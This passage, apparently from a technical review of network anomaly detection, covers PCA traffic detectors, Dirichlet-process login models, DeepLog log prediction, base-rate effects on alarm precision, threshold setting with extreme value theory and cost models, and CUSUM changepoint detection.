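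After an alarm, the software looks for the flow responsible. For each possible flow, it calculates how much extra or missing traffic along that route would best explain the residual, and subtracts it. It then picks the flow that leaves the smallest residual. This also gives an estimate of the surge's size in bytes.

To get a list of true anomalies for testing the method, the team used two conventional methods to find unusual spikes in individual flows. They had three weeks of detailed flow records, two from Sprint and one from Abilene. One conventional method modelled the daily and weekly cycles. Of the 26 larger spikes it found, the principal-component method detected 21 and identified the right flow for 18 of those. The principal-component method also raised 11 false alarms in 2,998 ordinary intervals, where the threshold should have allowed about three. The other conventional method used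 exponential smoothing. Tested against its list, the principal-component method detected 9 of 12 anomalies and raised 23 false alarms. The researchers think some of the false alarms were real anomalies whose size the conventional methods had underestimated.

These are good results for a method that uses only link totals, because they show it can recover most of what a conventional detector finds in much more detailed data. They give little indication of how many of the spikes were attacks or faults.

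The team also added artificial surges to every flow at every time of day. The method detected 93% of the large surges in the Sprint data and 90% in Abilene, but it did worse on the flows that carried the most traffic. Those flows vary a lot, so they help define the normal components, which then absorb part of any surge in them. In the extreme case of the web servers, a reading of (5, 5) has a multivariate distance of 5.1 but a residual of zero, because both servers rose together. An operator who wants to detect a general surge needs a separate alarm on total traffic.

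### How fragile the split is

Javitz and Valdes had considered factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, for NIDES. They rejected it because they expected the results to be hard to interpret and likely to confuse the security officer. Later experience with network traffic partly supports their concern.

Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran Lakhina's code on a week of data from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network. The team included Diot, who had helped develop the method. They used the entropy of addresses and port numbers instead of byte counts, and inspected the detected anomalies by hand.

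The results depended heavily on how many components counted as normal. With Geant's traffic grouped by the router where it entered, the false-positive rate ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as the number of components varied between two and six. With traffic grouped by incoming link, going from six components to eight raised the rate from 9.2% to 31.6%. The three-standard-deviation rule worked poorly for setting this number. For one data set it gave two components, which produced three times as many false positives as the best choice, and for another it gave none.

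A very large anomaly can also become part of the baseline. If one event causes enough of the week's variance, it shapes one of the first components, which the software then treats as normal. Ringberg and colleagues found a brief but drastic event in Geant that went largely undetected for this reason. They recommend removing such events before fitting the model. They also found that the usual way of tracing an alarm to its source depends on an assumption that often fails, and that it tends to attribute alarms to the same few places.

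The criticism has limits. The team counted anomalies on very small flows as false positives because network operators would not care about them, and it could not estimate how many anomalies the method missed. Still, anyone who adopts the method should expect to tune it for each network and retune it when the network changes.

### Sending less data to the centre

In the original form of the principal-component method, each router only counts the bytes on its links and sends every count to a central computer, which does the rest. The computation is fast, and in 2004 a laptop could find the components for a week of data in less than two seconds. Communication is more demanding if there are thousands of monitors, or if operators want readings every few seconds.

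Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *In-Network PCA and Anomaly Detection*, reduce communication by giving each monitor a filter. The monitor and the centre share a typical value R and a tolerance δ. While the readings stay between R − δ and R + δ, the monitor sends nothing and the centre uses R as the reading. When a reading falls outside this range, the monitor sends it with a new R, the average of its last five readings.

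If R is 100 and δ is 20, readings of 95, 110 and 118 stay on the machine, but a reading of 150 goes to the centre at once. The centre therefore has only approximate readings while the network is quiet and more accurate ones when something changes.

The centre also chooses the tolerances. A wider tolerance reduces the number of messages but distorts the covariance matrix, which shifts the components and the threshold. Huang and colleagues derived a formula for the expected distortion, so an operator can choose an acceptable error and calculate δ from it. They assumed that the errors at different monitors are independent and average zero.

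The simulation used a week of Abilene traffic with seven anomalies that the centralised method had found, plus 70 artificial ones. At one setting, the filters removed more than 90% of the messages. The detector then missed about 4% of the anomalies, and about 6% of its alarms were false. This is a small loss of accuracy for a large reduction in messages, but the comparison treats the centralised method as correct, so it doesn't count any anomalies that method missed.

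### Who connects to whom

When an intruder uses stolen passwords to log in quietly to one machine after another, the pairs of machines that connect may be unusual, even though the intrusion will not show up in traffic volumes. For example, a receptionist's computer might connect to a database server it has never contacted before.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, in *Network-wide anomaly detection via the Dirichlet process*, built a detector for such pairs. Each destination computer has its own model of which sources connect to it. After n connections, of which nₓ came from source x, the probability that the next one comes from x is

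P(x) = (αF₀(x) + nₓ) / (α + n)

F₀ is a guess made before seeing any data, and here it gives every computer in the network the same probability. The guess counts as much as α observed connections. The formula comes from the Dirichlet process, a standard statistical model for unknown probabilities, and it leaves some probability for sources that have never connected.

The model then turns this probability into a p-value, the probability under the baseline of an observation at least as extreme as the one seen. Here, this is the sum of P over all sources no more probable than the actual one. Suppose a server in a network of 1,000 computers has received 96 connections, and α is 4.

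| Source | Connections so far | P(x) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 6 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| D, never seen before | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |

The probability that D in particular connects next is tiny, but 997 computers have never connected to the server, and the chance that the next connection comes from one of them is about 4%. New sources are common enough that a single one is weak evidence.

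The detector becomes useful when it combines evidence about one source from many destinations, in two stages. First, it takes the smallest p-value, p, among the m connections between each pair of machines. A small minimum is more likely to occur by chance when there are more connections, so the detector replaces p with 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the probability that the smallest of m independent p-values would be p or less. A single connection from D keeps its score of 0.04. If D makes five connections to the same machine and the smallest p-value is still 0.04, the score is about 0.18.

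The detector then combines the scores of all the destinations that a source has contacted, using Fisher's method:

s = −2 Σ ln p

If nothing is wrong and the scores are independent, s approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per destination, which gives one p-value for the source. If D makes a single connection to each of ten servers and its score at each is 0.04, then s is 64.4 and the combined p-value is about 1.5 in a million.

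That calculation assumes independence, as does the comparison of similar machines. Suppose D is a new backup server that an administrator has set up to contact all ten machines. The ten surprising connections then result from a single decision and count as only one piece of evidence, so the combined p-value is far too small. An analyst who knows about the backup server can dismiss the alarm in seconds, but the model has no way to do so.

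Heard and Rubin-Delanchy tested the detector on an earlier release of data from Los Alamos, which covers 58 days and about 337 million login events. A red team, a group of security testers who act as intruders, attacked the network during that time. The laboratory labelled 749 events from four source computers as the red team's. The detector ranked all 16,230 source computers from most to least anomalous.

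| Source computer | Red-team events / all events | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| C17693 | 701 / 1,717 | 5 |
| C18025 | 3 / 101 | 94 |
| C19932 | 19 / 10,008 | 5,347 |
| C22409 | 26 / 36,253 | 7,172 |

C17693 shows why it helps to look from the destination's side. A busy computer could also contact 534 machines, as C17693 did, but many of those machines rarely received connections from it. In the two sources that the detector missed, thousands of ordinary logins diluted a few malicious ones. The top-ranked computer, C15244, has no labelled events as a source, but the red team did log in to it, so it may be another real detection. Because the labels are incomplete, it is unknown how many of the other machines near the top were harmless.

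An analyst would have to investigate 94 machines to reach both known sources, which is feasible for a two-month period. But the test was easier than live monitoring, because the detector ranked the sources using all 58 days of data and set α for each destination to the number of different sources that eventually connected to it. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy argue that an operator could easily learn this number in advance. The model also ignores the time of each login and never discounts old ones, unlike Burgess's weekly baseline.

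Most of the work could be done locally. Each destination can calculate p-values from its own counts and reduce all its connections from one source to a single score. The centre can then combine the evidence about each source from these scores, without the individual logins. In the test, however, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy processed the whole data set on a computing cluster, dividing the work by destination, then by pair and finally by source.

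Local calculation is a security risk, because an intruder who controls a machine may be able to falsify its reports. SRI ran its prototype on separate workstations partly to make tampering harder. The monitored computer only selected and formatted the records, which greatly reduced the data the workstations had to process.

### Predicting the next line of a log

Counts and connections leave out most of what programs write in their logs. A log line is free text, so software has to convert it to a regular form before fitting a baseline to it. Software usually does this by separating the fixed words from the parts that change. "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes the message template "Took * seconds to build instance", with the value 10 stored separately. A program has a limited number of statements that write to the log, so it has a limited number of templates.

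One simple model counts how often each template appears in a task and applies principal component analysis to the counts. It can detect a missing or repeated message, but it ignores order, so a task that logs the creation of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and then its deletion has the same counts as one that logs the deletion first.

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats the sequence of templates as a kind of language and trains a neural network to predict the next template. The network is a long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. It trains only on logs from normal operation. From the sequence 22, 5, 11, 9, where each number stands for a template, it learns that 9 can follow 22, 5 and 11.

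When a new line arrives, DeepLog uses the previous h templates to calculate a probability for every template that could come next. It accepts the line if its template is among the g most probable, and otherwise raises an alarm. It has to accept several templates because a healthy program can often do more than one thing next. After trying to reach another computer, for example, it might log either "Waiting for * to respond" or "Connected to *".

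DeepLog's defaults are h = 10 and g = 9. One of its test data sets, from a distributed file system, has only 29 templates, so DeepLog accepts nearly a third of them at every step. Reducing g has the same effect as lowering an alarm threshold. Du and colleagues suggest setting g to the largest number of branches at any point in the program's normal workflow.

A log line can have the right template and still contain an abnormal value, such as when building a virtual machine takes 200 seconds instead of the usual 10. DeepLog also trains a separate neural network for each template to predict the values in the line and the time since the previous one. It fits a bell curve to the prediction errors on normal data it did not train on, and raises an alarm when a new error is too large to be likely under that curve. In one experiment, the researchers slowed the computer network twice while virtual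 machines were starting, and DeepLog detected both slowdowns from the unusual times.

DeepLog also builds a diagram of each task's normal steps to help people understand an alarm. In one example, the log entry for destroying a virtual machine should be followed by one for deleting the machine's files, but an error message appears instead. The analyst can see from the diagram that the failure happened during the clean-up.

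If a user marks an alarm as false, DeepLog trains on the log sequence that caused it and becomes more likely to accept that sequence next time. This helps when a software update introduces new messages. But if an analyst wrongly dismisses an alarm caused by an intruder, DeepLog becomes more likely to miss the same activity later.

The neural network may not be essential. On the file-system logs, a simple table recording which template follows which did nearly as well, much as Warrender and colleagues had found with system calls. The network's advantage should be greater when several tasks write to the same log and their lines are interleaved.

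In a distributed system, the log lines about one task may come from several machines. Du and colleagues ran a small cloud service on ten computers and forwarded the logs of three of its programs for analysis. Many lines contain an identifier, such as the number of a virtual machine, that software can use to group the lines by task and put them in order. Each computer could turn its own lines into templates and send only the template number, identifier, time and values to a central computer. The central computer would still need an entry for every line, because a missing or misplaced line may be the anomaly. The machines' clocks must also agree, or the central computer may put normal events in an abnormal order. If a task runs entirely on one machine, that machine can run a copy of the trained model and send only the alarms.

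Templates discard details that sometimes matter. In a set of network security logs with known suspicious events, DeepLog detected a denial-of-service attack, three port scans and an attack that began by deceiving a user. It missed the first appearance of an undocumented computer on the network, probably because the template replaces the computer's address with an asterisk, so its log line looks like those from other computers. The Dirichlet-process model would give that computer a low p-value at any server with a long history and few regular visitors.

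## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Because harmful records are so rare, a detector that flags only one harmless record in a thousand can still produce almost nothing but false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how low the false alarm rate has to be before people can rely on the alarms. That limit depends on the base rate, the proportion of records that are harmful, which few operators know.

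### Precision and the base rate

Let I mean that a record belongs to an intrusion, and A that it raises an alarm. Precision is P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. By Bayes' theorem,

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / P(A)

Both intrusive and harmless records can raise alarms, so P(A) is the sum of two terms. If B is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the formula becomes

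precision = Bd / (Bd + (1 − B)f)

Axelsson considered an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day the site writes a million audit records and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate of records affected by an intrusion is therefore 20 in a million.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision, d = 100% | Precision, d = 70% |
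|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The detection rate affects precision much less than the false alarm rate does. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, catching every intrusive record instead of 70% of them raises precision by only about four points, but cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 raises it by about 50 points. As a rough rule, at least half the alarms are real only if the false alarm rate f is no larger than the base rate B times the detection rate d. The rule also applies to alarms about AI agents, whose harmful actions are presumably a small share of what they do.

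Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records at this site correctly.

### Which assumptions matter

The number of intrusions is a guess, as Axelsson admits. If the site suffered one a month instead of two a day, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of only about 3%, even if the detector flagged every record of an intrusion. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. The figure of ten records per intrusion is better supported, because it comes from a study of the traces intrusions left in the logs of one operating system.

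Axelsson also assumed that the site has one security officer, who has other duties and can tolerate about half the alarms being false. He had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its alerts were false. Twenty years later, *Cry Wolf* (2020) still found few quantitative experiments on security analysts. It also reported that intrusion detectors often have "false alarm rates above 95%", apparently meaning that more than 95% of their alarms are false.

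An analyst's tolerance for false alarms probably depends on how long each one takes to check. Dismissing 20 false alarms to find a real intrusion is worthwhile if each takes a minute, but not if each takes half a day.

The most debatable assumption for anomaly detection is that the detector judges each small group of records separately. Axelsson concedes that this may not suit detectors that watch a user over time, because someone using a stolen account would probably affect far more than ten records. Suppose instead that a detector gives each of 24 users one score a day, and an intruder uses one account on one day a month. The base rate is then 1 in 720. With a detection rate of 70%, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000 is enough for half the alarms to be real.

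That still permits no more false alarms than detections, although it sounds much easier than 1 in 100,000. The real advantage is that each decision uses a whole day of evidence, so the scores may separate intruders from ordinary users more cleanly, but the alarm may come a day late. A detector can also accumulate evidence continuously and set its threshold on the running total, as the next section explains. Axelsson seems justified in defending his scenario as a description of more immediate attacks, often over the network, where the defender has no long record of the intruder to study.

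Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests. Two statistical anomaly detectors from a 1993 study by Helman and Liepins had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues tried on system calls came close to the requirement, but he was reluctant to generalise from one method of selecting data.

### How alarms multiply

Most networks have many detectors, and their false alarms add up. If a metric follows a bell curve, an alarm set at three standard deviations from the mean in either direction will go off on 0.27% of harmless readings. Burgess's weekly baseline has 2,016 five-minute slots, so each metric would produce about 5.4 false alarms a week. A network of 1,000 hosts with 20 metrics each would produce about 109,000 a week, or roughly 11 a minute.

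Suppose the staff can investigate ten alarms a day, or 70 a week. On Gaussian data, a threshold of about 4.8 standard deviations would keep false alarms to that number. On other data there could be far more, since Chebyshev's inequality only limits them to 1.8 million a week at the same threshold.

The average number of false alarms is the same whether or not the metrics are correlated, but correlation makes false alarms arrive in bursts. A public holiday could set off thousands in an hour, and then there might be none for days. Staff who could investigate a week's alarms if they were spread evenly may be unable to keep up when they arrive all at once.

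### Matching the alarms to the staff

One solution is to choose the threshold from the number of alarms that people can investigate. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed proposed doing this with p-values in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017). As in Heard and Rubin-Delanchy's detector, the p-value is the total probability of all outcomes no more likely than the one observed. If harmless data follow the baseline, the chance of a p-value of β or less is at most β. This holds whether the baseline is a bell curve, a Poisson distribution or a table of port-number probabilities, so thousands of dissimilar detectors can use the same threshold.

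If N scores arrive in some period and the staff can handle M alarms, the threshold is

β = M / N

and the expected number of alarms is at most M. The network with 20,000 metrics produces about 40 million scores a week, so a limit of 70 alarms gives a threshold of 1.7 in a million.

Bridges and colleagues tested the method on synthetic network traffic with a staged attack. They gave each of 1,246 internal addresses two detectors, one for the port numbers it used and one for the balance between data sent and received. Together the detectors produced about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes. A limit of one alarm a minute gave a threshold of 0.000215, and the system averaged 0.64 alarms a minute. A threshold of 0.003, equivalent to the three-standard-deviation rule, produced about 14 a minute, and a threshold of 0.02 produced about 50.

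The average can fall below the limit when a model has only a few possible outcomes. If three outcomes have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, any threshold below 1/6 gives no alarms and a threshold of 1/6 flags a sixth of the data, so the operator cannot get an alarm rate between zero and a sixth.

The method controls analysts' workload but doesn't guarantee that attacks will be detected. In the test, lowering the threshold from 0.003 to 0.000215 raised precision from 73% to 86%, but reduced the share of attack observations that raised an alarm from 7.6% to 0.4%. Such a low detection rate may be acceptable, because an analyst needs only a few alarms to discover an attack that produces thousands of records, and the number of alarms rose sharply when the attacker began scanning the network.

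The precision figures are harder to rely on, because precision depends on how common attacks are. Together with the detection and false alarm rates, they imply that about 5% of the observations in the test belonged to the attack. At Axelsson's base rate of 2 in 100,000, the same detector with the stricter threshold would have a precision of about 0.2%, meaning that about one alarm in 440 would be real.

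When traffic varies, the software can recalculate the threshold every minute as β = r/rₖ, where r is the acceptable number of alarms per minute and rₖ is the recent number of scores per minute. Bridges and colleagues point out that an attacker could flood the network with data, which would push the threshold towards zero and hide the attack. They suggest a separate detector for the data rate. They also stress that M is an average and not a cap, so a burst of very unusual events will still raise a burst of alarms.

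The guarantee fails when harmless data do not follow the baseline. Bridges and colleagues showed this with traffic from an office of about 50 researchers, using an existing detector that fitted a multivariate bell curve to the pattern of connections in each half-minute. A threshold of 0.01 should have raised about two alarms in 200 intervals, but it raised more than 60. The detector's designers had excluded the most outlying 15% of the data from the fit to keep unknown attacks out of the baseline, which probably made the curve too narrow.

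Such a mismatch can mean that the model needs refitting. But a real attack also produces more alarms than expected, so an operator should investigate the alarms before refitting the model.

### Fitting the extreme tail

A threshold of 1.7 in a million requires the baseline to be accurate about very rare readings. With one reading every five minutes, a single metric would produce a harmless reading that extreme only about once every five and a half years, so nobody has enough history to find this threshold by counting past readings.

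After a North Sea storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, scientists faced a similar problem. They had to find a dike height that waves would almost never exceed, although the records did not include the worst waves. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) applies the statistics of such extremes to alarm thresholds. For most common distributions, the amounts by which readings exceed a high level approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. The software therefore needs to model only the extreme readings.

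It first collects about 1,000 readings and chooses a starting level t, which Siffer and colleagues set at the 98th percentile. It subtracts t from each of the readings above that level, about 20 in this case, and fits the curve to the results. The curve has a scale s and a shape γ. A positive γ means a long tail, zero means a tail that shrinks exponentially, and a negative γ means that the readings have an upper limit. If Nₜ of the n readings exceed t, the estimated chance of exceeding some higher value z is

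P(X > z) ≈ (Nₜ/n) × (1 + γ(z − t)/s)^(−1/γ)

Setting this equal to the acceptable probability q and solving for z gives the alarm threshold:

z = t + (s/γ) × ( (qn/Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1 )

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 connection counts exceed 50, and that the fitted scale is 10 and the fitted shape is 0.2. For a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is about 144 connections. A shape of 0 would give a threshold of 103, and a shape of 0.4 would give 233. With only 20 counts above 50, the standard error of the shape is about 0.27, so it is hard to tell from the data which of the three shapes is right.

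A lower starting level t would provide more readings, but some would not belong to the tail. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between variance and bias. More data help with both, so the streaming version of the method improves its estimate as readings arrive. When a new reading falls between t and the alarm threshold, the software adds it to the tail and refits the curve. It leaves out readings that raise an alarm, so that a large attack does not become part of the baseline.

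The method does not require the readings to follow a particular distribution, but it assumes that they are independent and that their distribution does not change over time. Most computer metrics violate both assumptions. A thousand readings taken five minutes apart cover only three and a half days, so a threshold fitted from Monday to Thursday may be wrong for Sunday.

Siffer and colleagues offer a second version for drifting data, which first subtracts a moving average of recent normal readings. They ran it on a satellite's measurements of a magnetic field. The peaks tended to rise above the trend early in the record and fall below it later. The upper threshold stayed too high in the later part because the software was still using all the earlier peaks. Keeping only the most recent peaks would help, but would leave fewer data for the fit.

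It probably makes more sense to fit the tail to anomaly scores, after a weekly baseline has removed the regular pattern, than to the raw readings. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the tail to the highest 2% of scores. It requires at least 30 scores above the starting level, or about 1,500 in total, and limits the threshold's change to 5% from one window to the next. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) uses a tail fit to detect signalling storms, which are floods of control messages in mobile networks.

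The original test on network traffic gives only limited support. Siffer and colleagues measured the share of packets that were connection requests in each 50-millisecond window, since a high share can indicate a scan. They set the initial threshold using one day's traffic and tested the method on the next day's. It detected 86% of the malicious flows with a false alarm rate below 4% when q was 1 in 10,000.

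These rates count flows, but q applies to time windows. When a window raised an alarm, the researchers flagged every flow in it, including harmless ones. The test therefore shows that the method can find scans, but not whether the false alarm rate for windows matched q.

There is even less evidence about very low false alarm rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that a tail fit can in principle reach rates below 1/N, where N is the number of past scores, but it tests only rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Operators of a network that needs a rate of 1.7 in a million would be relying on a long extrapolation. They should compare the number of alarms with the expected number, as Bridges and colleagues do, and distrust the fit if the two differ much.

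### Minimising the expected cost

Staffing levels are a practical limit, but they say nothing about how many alarms are worth investigating. For that, an operator has to compare the cost of a false alarm, F, with the cost of a missed attack, M. The expected cost per observation is

cost = F × (1 − B) × f + M × B × (1 − d)

Both f and d depend on the threshold, and the best threshold gives the lowest total. In the invented example of failed logins, a threshold of 2 instead of 3 produces 212 more false alarms and 24 fewer misses. The lower threshold is better if a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

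A fixed cost for each miss is often unrealistic, because damage grows while an attack continues. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, include the detection delay, the time between the start of an attack and the alarm. Over T time steps, the defender's loss is

L = C × FP(η) × T + Σ D(k)

where C is the cost of investigating a false alarm, FP(η) is the false alarm rate at threshold η, and D(k) is the damage from an undetected attack at time k. The sum runs from the start of the attack until the alarm. Raising the threshold reduces the first term but lengthens the delay. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the threshold and strikes at the most damaging time.

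One example is a water network whose sensors an attacker has compromised. Damage is proportional to the demand for water, which changes over the day. With C set at 8, the best fixed threshold allows an attack to continue for six hours and gives a loss of 181.86. If the threshold can vary, the best schedule makes the detector very sensitive around midday, when demand is high, and insensitive in the early hours. The loss falls to 138.88, even with a penalty of 10 for each change of threshold. The advantage disappears when the penalty is 45 or more.

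The numbers are only illustrative. Damage accounts for 99 of the 181.86 loss, and the remainder corresponds to a false alarm in about 43% of all hours, which no real control room would accept. The rate is this high partly because the formula assumes that an attack is certain during the day. If attacks happened once a year, the damage term would need a weight of 1/365, and the best threshold would probably be close to the least sensitive one available.

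The method fails when its figures for costs, damage or the frequency of attacks are wrong, and most organisations can only guess at these. A rough calculation is still useful, because the same threshold may be reasonable whether a miss costs 500 or 5,000 times as much as a false alarm.

### The price of wider coverage

*ClouDens* (Doan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off more clearly, using data from the IBM Cloud Console, the website through which customers manage their IBM services. The study concentrated on failed requests and divided the metrics into eight groups, by whether the error was on the client's or the server's side and whether the metric was a count, an average, a minimum or a maximum. A neural network for each group predicted the next readings, and the system raised an alarm if the prediction errors in any selected group were unusually large.

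The test period covered three months and contained 19 known anomalies, which IBM's staff had recorded in an issue tracker, chat messages and test logs. The results below use the multivariate distance to score the prediction errors. A false alarm is a flagged five-minute interval outside the known anomalies.

| Groups in use | Anomalies found | False alarms | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (both counts) | 10 of 19 | 153 | 2.01 |
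| 4 (best-scoring set of four) | 10 of 19 | 225 | 2.78 |
| 8 (all) | 13 of 19 | 402 | 4.98 |

Using eight groups instead of two detected three more anomalies but raised 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each additional anomaly. The set of four detected the same number of anomalies as the pair, with one more from the issue tracker, one more from the chat messages and two fewer from the test logs. All eight groups together missed six anomalies.

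The value of the extra coverage depends on how much worse it is to miss an anomaly than to raise a false alarm. Doan and colleagues used a scoring scheme in which finding an anomaly instead of missing it can offset at most about 27 false alarms, so the eight-group version scored much worse than the pair. An operator who considered an outage 100 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer all eight groups. Most teams can manage five alarms a day, and some of the false alarms may have been real problems that nobody recorded.

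### How often the detector runs

An automatic response also changes the balance between false alarms and missed anomalies. *Modeling Anomaly Detection in Cloud Services* (Job Antunes Grabher, Machida and Ropars, 2025) simulates a cloud service that adds a second copy of itself whenever a detector raises an alarm. Nobody investigates the alarm, so a false one only uses some extra computing for about a minute. A missed anomaly slows the service and crashes it after 60 seconds on average.

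Job Antunes Grabher and colleagues scored simulated detectors by a combination of response time and use of computing resources. One had a detection rate of 50% and a precision of 95%, and another had a detection rate of 95% and a precision of 79%. When the detectors ran every second or half-second, the more precise one did better and nearly matched a detector that was excellent in both respects. When they ran every five or ten seconds, the one with the higher detection rate did better.

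A detector that runs often gets many chances to find the same anomaly. Under the model's settings, the chance of a crash before detection is about 3% for the precise detector and 2% for the other if they run every second, and about 25% and 15% if they run every ten seconds. Running more often also produces more false alarms. The precise detector raises about 4 an hour and the other about 36 if they run every second, and a tenth as many if they run every ten seconds.

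The detectors ranked in much the same order at rates from 1 to 12 anomalies an hour. Precision was less of an advantage when the service crashed sooner, because the detector had fewer chances to catch the anomaly before the crash.

The results apply less well to security teams. In the simulation, false alarms make the service faster by giving it spare capacity, and a detector that guesses at random gives the lowest response times. An analyst gets no such benefit from a false alarm. The model also treats each check as independent, so a detector that misses an anomaly has the same chance of finding it a second later. In practice, two checks a second apart use nearly the same data, so a detector that misses a quiet intruder once will probably miss them again.

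## Detecting a lasting change quickly

With a threshold at three standard deviations, the server that averages 40 failed logins an hour raises an alarm only above 70. Suppose an intruder adds ten guesses an hour, which is one standard deviation. If the counts follow a bell curve, each hour now has a 2.3% chance of passing the threshold, so the alarm comes after 44 hours on average. But about 84% of the hours during the attack are above the old average, and a long run of such hours is hard to explain by chance even if no single hour stands out.

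Changepoint detection looks for lasting changes by keeping a running total of the evidence. On this server, the best-known method, CUSUM, would raise the alarm about 10 hours after the change began, with no more false alarms than the fixed threshold (one every 741 hours on average).

CUSUM's advantage disappears for large changes. Either method would need about two hours to detect a jump of three standard deviations in the average, and the fixed threshold is slightly faster for bigger jumps. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, the manual page for a quality-control program, recommends CUSUM particularly for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. An operator can easily run both methods.

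### Two running totals

CUSUM and its main rival, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, both begin by asking how much better a reading fits the changed state than the normal one. Let f(x) be the probability density of a reading x in normal conditions, and g(x) its density after the change. The likelihood ratio is Λ = g(x)/f(x), and the log-likelihood ratio is

L = log( g(x) / f(x) )

where log is the natural logarithm. L is positive when the reading fits the change better. If the readings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their values of L add up.

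On the login server, let x be the number of standard deviations by which an hour's failure count exceeds the normal mean. For a rise of one standard deviation in the mean, L is x − 0.5. An hour with 40 failures scores −0.5, one with 45 scores 0, and one with 60 scores +1.5.

E. S. Page published CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954 for quality control in industry. After each reading the software updates a total W, which starts at zero:

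W = max(0, W + L)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. A normal hour scores −0.5 on average, so without the floor at zero, W would be near −500 after 1,000 normal hours. An attack that added 0.5 an hour would then need another 1,000 hours to bring W back to zero.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure also starts at zero, but uses

R = (1 + R) × Λ

and raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold A. The two totals treat the unknown starting time of the change differently. W is the evidence for the single most likely starting time. R adds together the likelihood ratios for every possible starting time.

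The table follows both totals through eight invented hours, with the guessing under way from the third.

| Hour | Failed logins | L | W | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 42 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 53 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 49 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 58 | +1.3 | 2.5 | 34 |
| 6 | 44 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 31 |
| 7 | 56 | +1.1 | 3.5 | 97 |
| 8 | 60 | +1.5 | 5.0 | 440 |

Setting h to about 4.8 and A to about 415 gives both procedures the same false-alarm rate as the fixed threshold. With these settings, both raise the alarm in the eighth hour, although no hour had more than 60 failures.

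### The average run length and the delay

A false alarm rate per reading is awkward to use with a running total, because each total depends on the previous ones. Statisticians instead use the average run length to a false alarm, which is the average number of readings before the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The login server's average is 741 readings.

Setting the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold A to γ is enough to give an average run length of at least γ. In normal conditions Λ averages exactly 1, so each update increases R by an average of 1, and R needs at least A readings, on average, to reach A. For CUSUM the equivalent threshold is h = log γ. This works because W tracks the largest of the terms that R adds up, so CUSUM with this threshold never raises its first alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does.

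The rule sets the threshold h higher than necessary. For an average run length of 741, it gives h = 6.6, although 4.8 would be enough. The average can also be misleading because the time to a false alarm varies a lot, and about one run in ten ends within a tenth of the average. Any detector of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas stricter tests limit the chance of ever raising one.

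After a real change, the delay is roughly h/I, where I is the average value of L in the changed state. On the login server, I is 0.5, so the delay is about 4.8/0.5, or 10 hours. For a rise of δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

Because h grows only with the logarithm of γ, reducing false alarms adds little delay. On the login server, making them ten times rarer adds log(10)/0.5, or 4.6 hours. With a threshold on single readings, the same reduction would lengthen the delay from 44 hours to about 240.

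The difference is much greater on a large network. The network with 20,000 metrics, each read every five minutes, needed a threshold of about 4.8 standard deviations on single readings. If one metric rose by one standard deviation, an alarm with that threshold would take about six weeks to detect the change. CUSUM on every metric would take about two and a half hours. Both figures assume independent readings that follow a bell curve, so they make both methods look better than they are.

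### In what sense each procedure is optimal

Among procedures with the same average run length, no single one has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay (2012), in *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, explain how CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are each optimal by a different standard.

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any procedure with at least the same average run length. Its delay is longest when the earlier readings have left W at zero at the moment of the change. Gary Lorden proposed judging procedures by their worst-case delay in 1971 and showed that CUSUM is close to optimal by this standard when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal.

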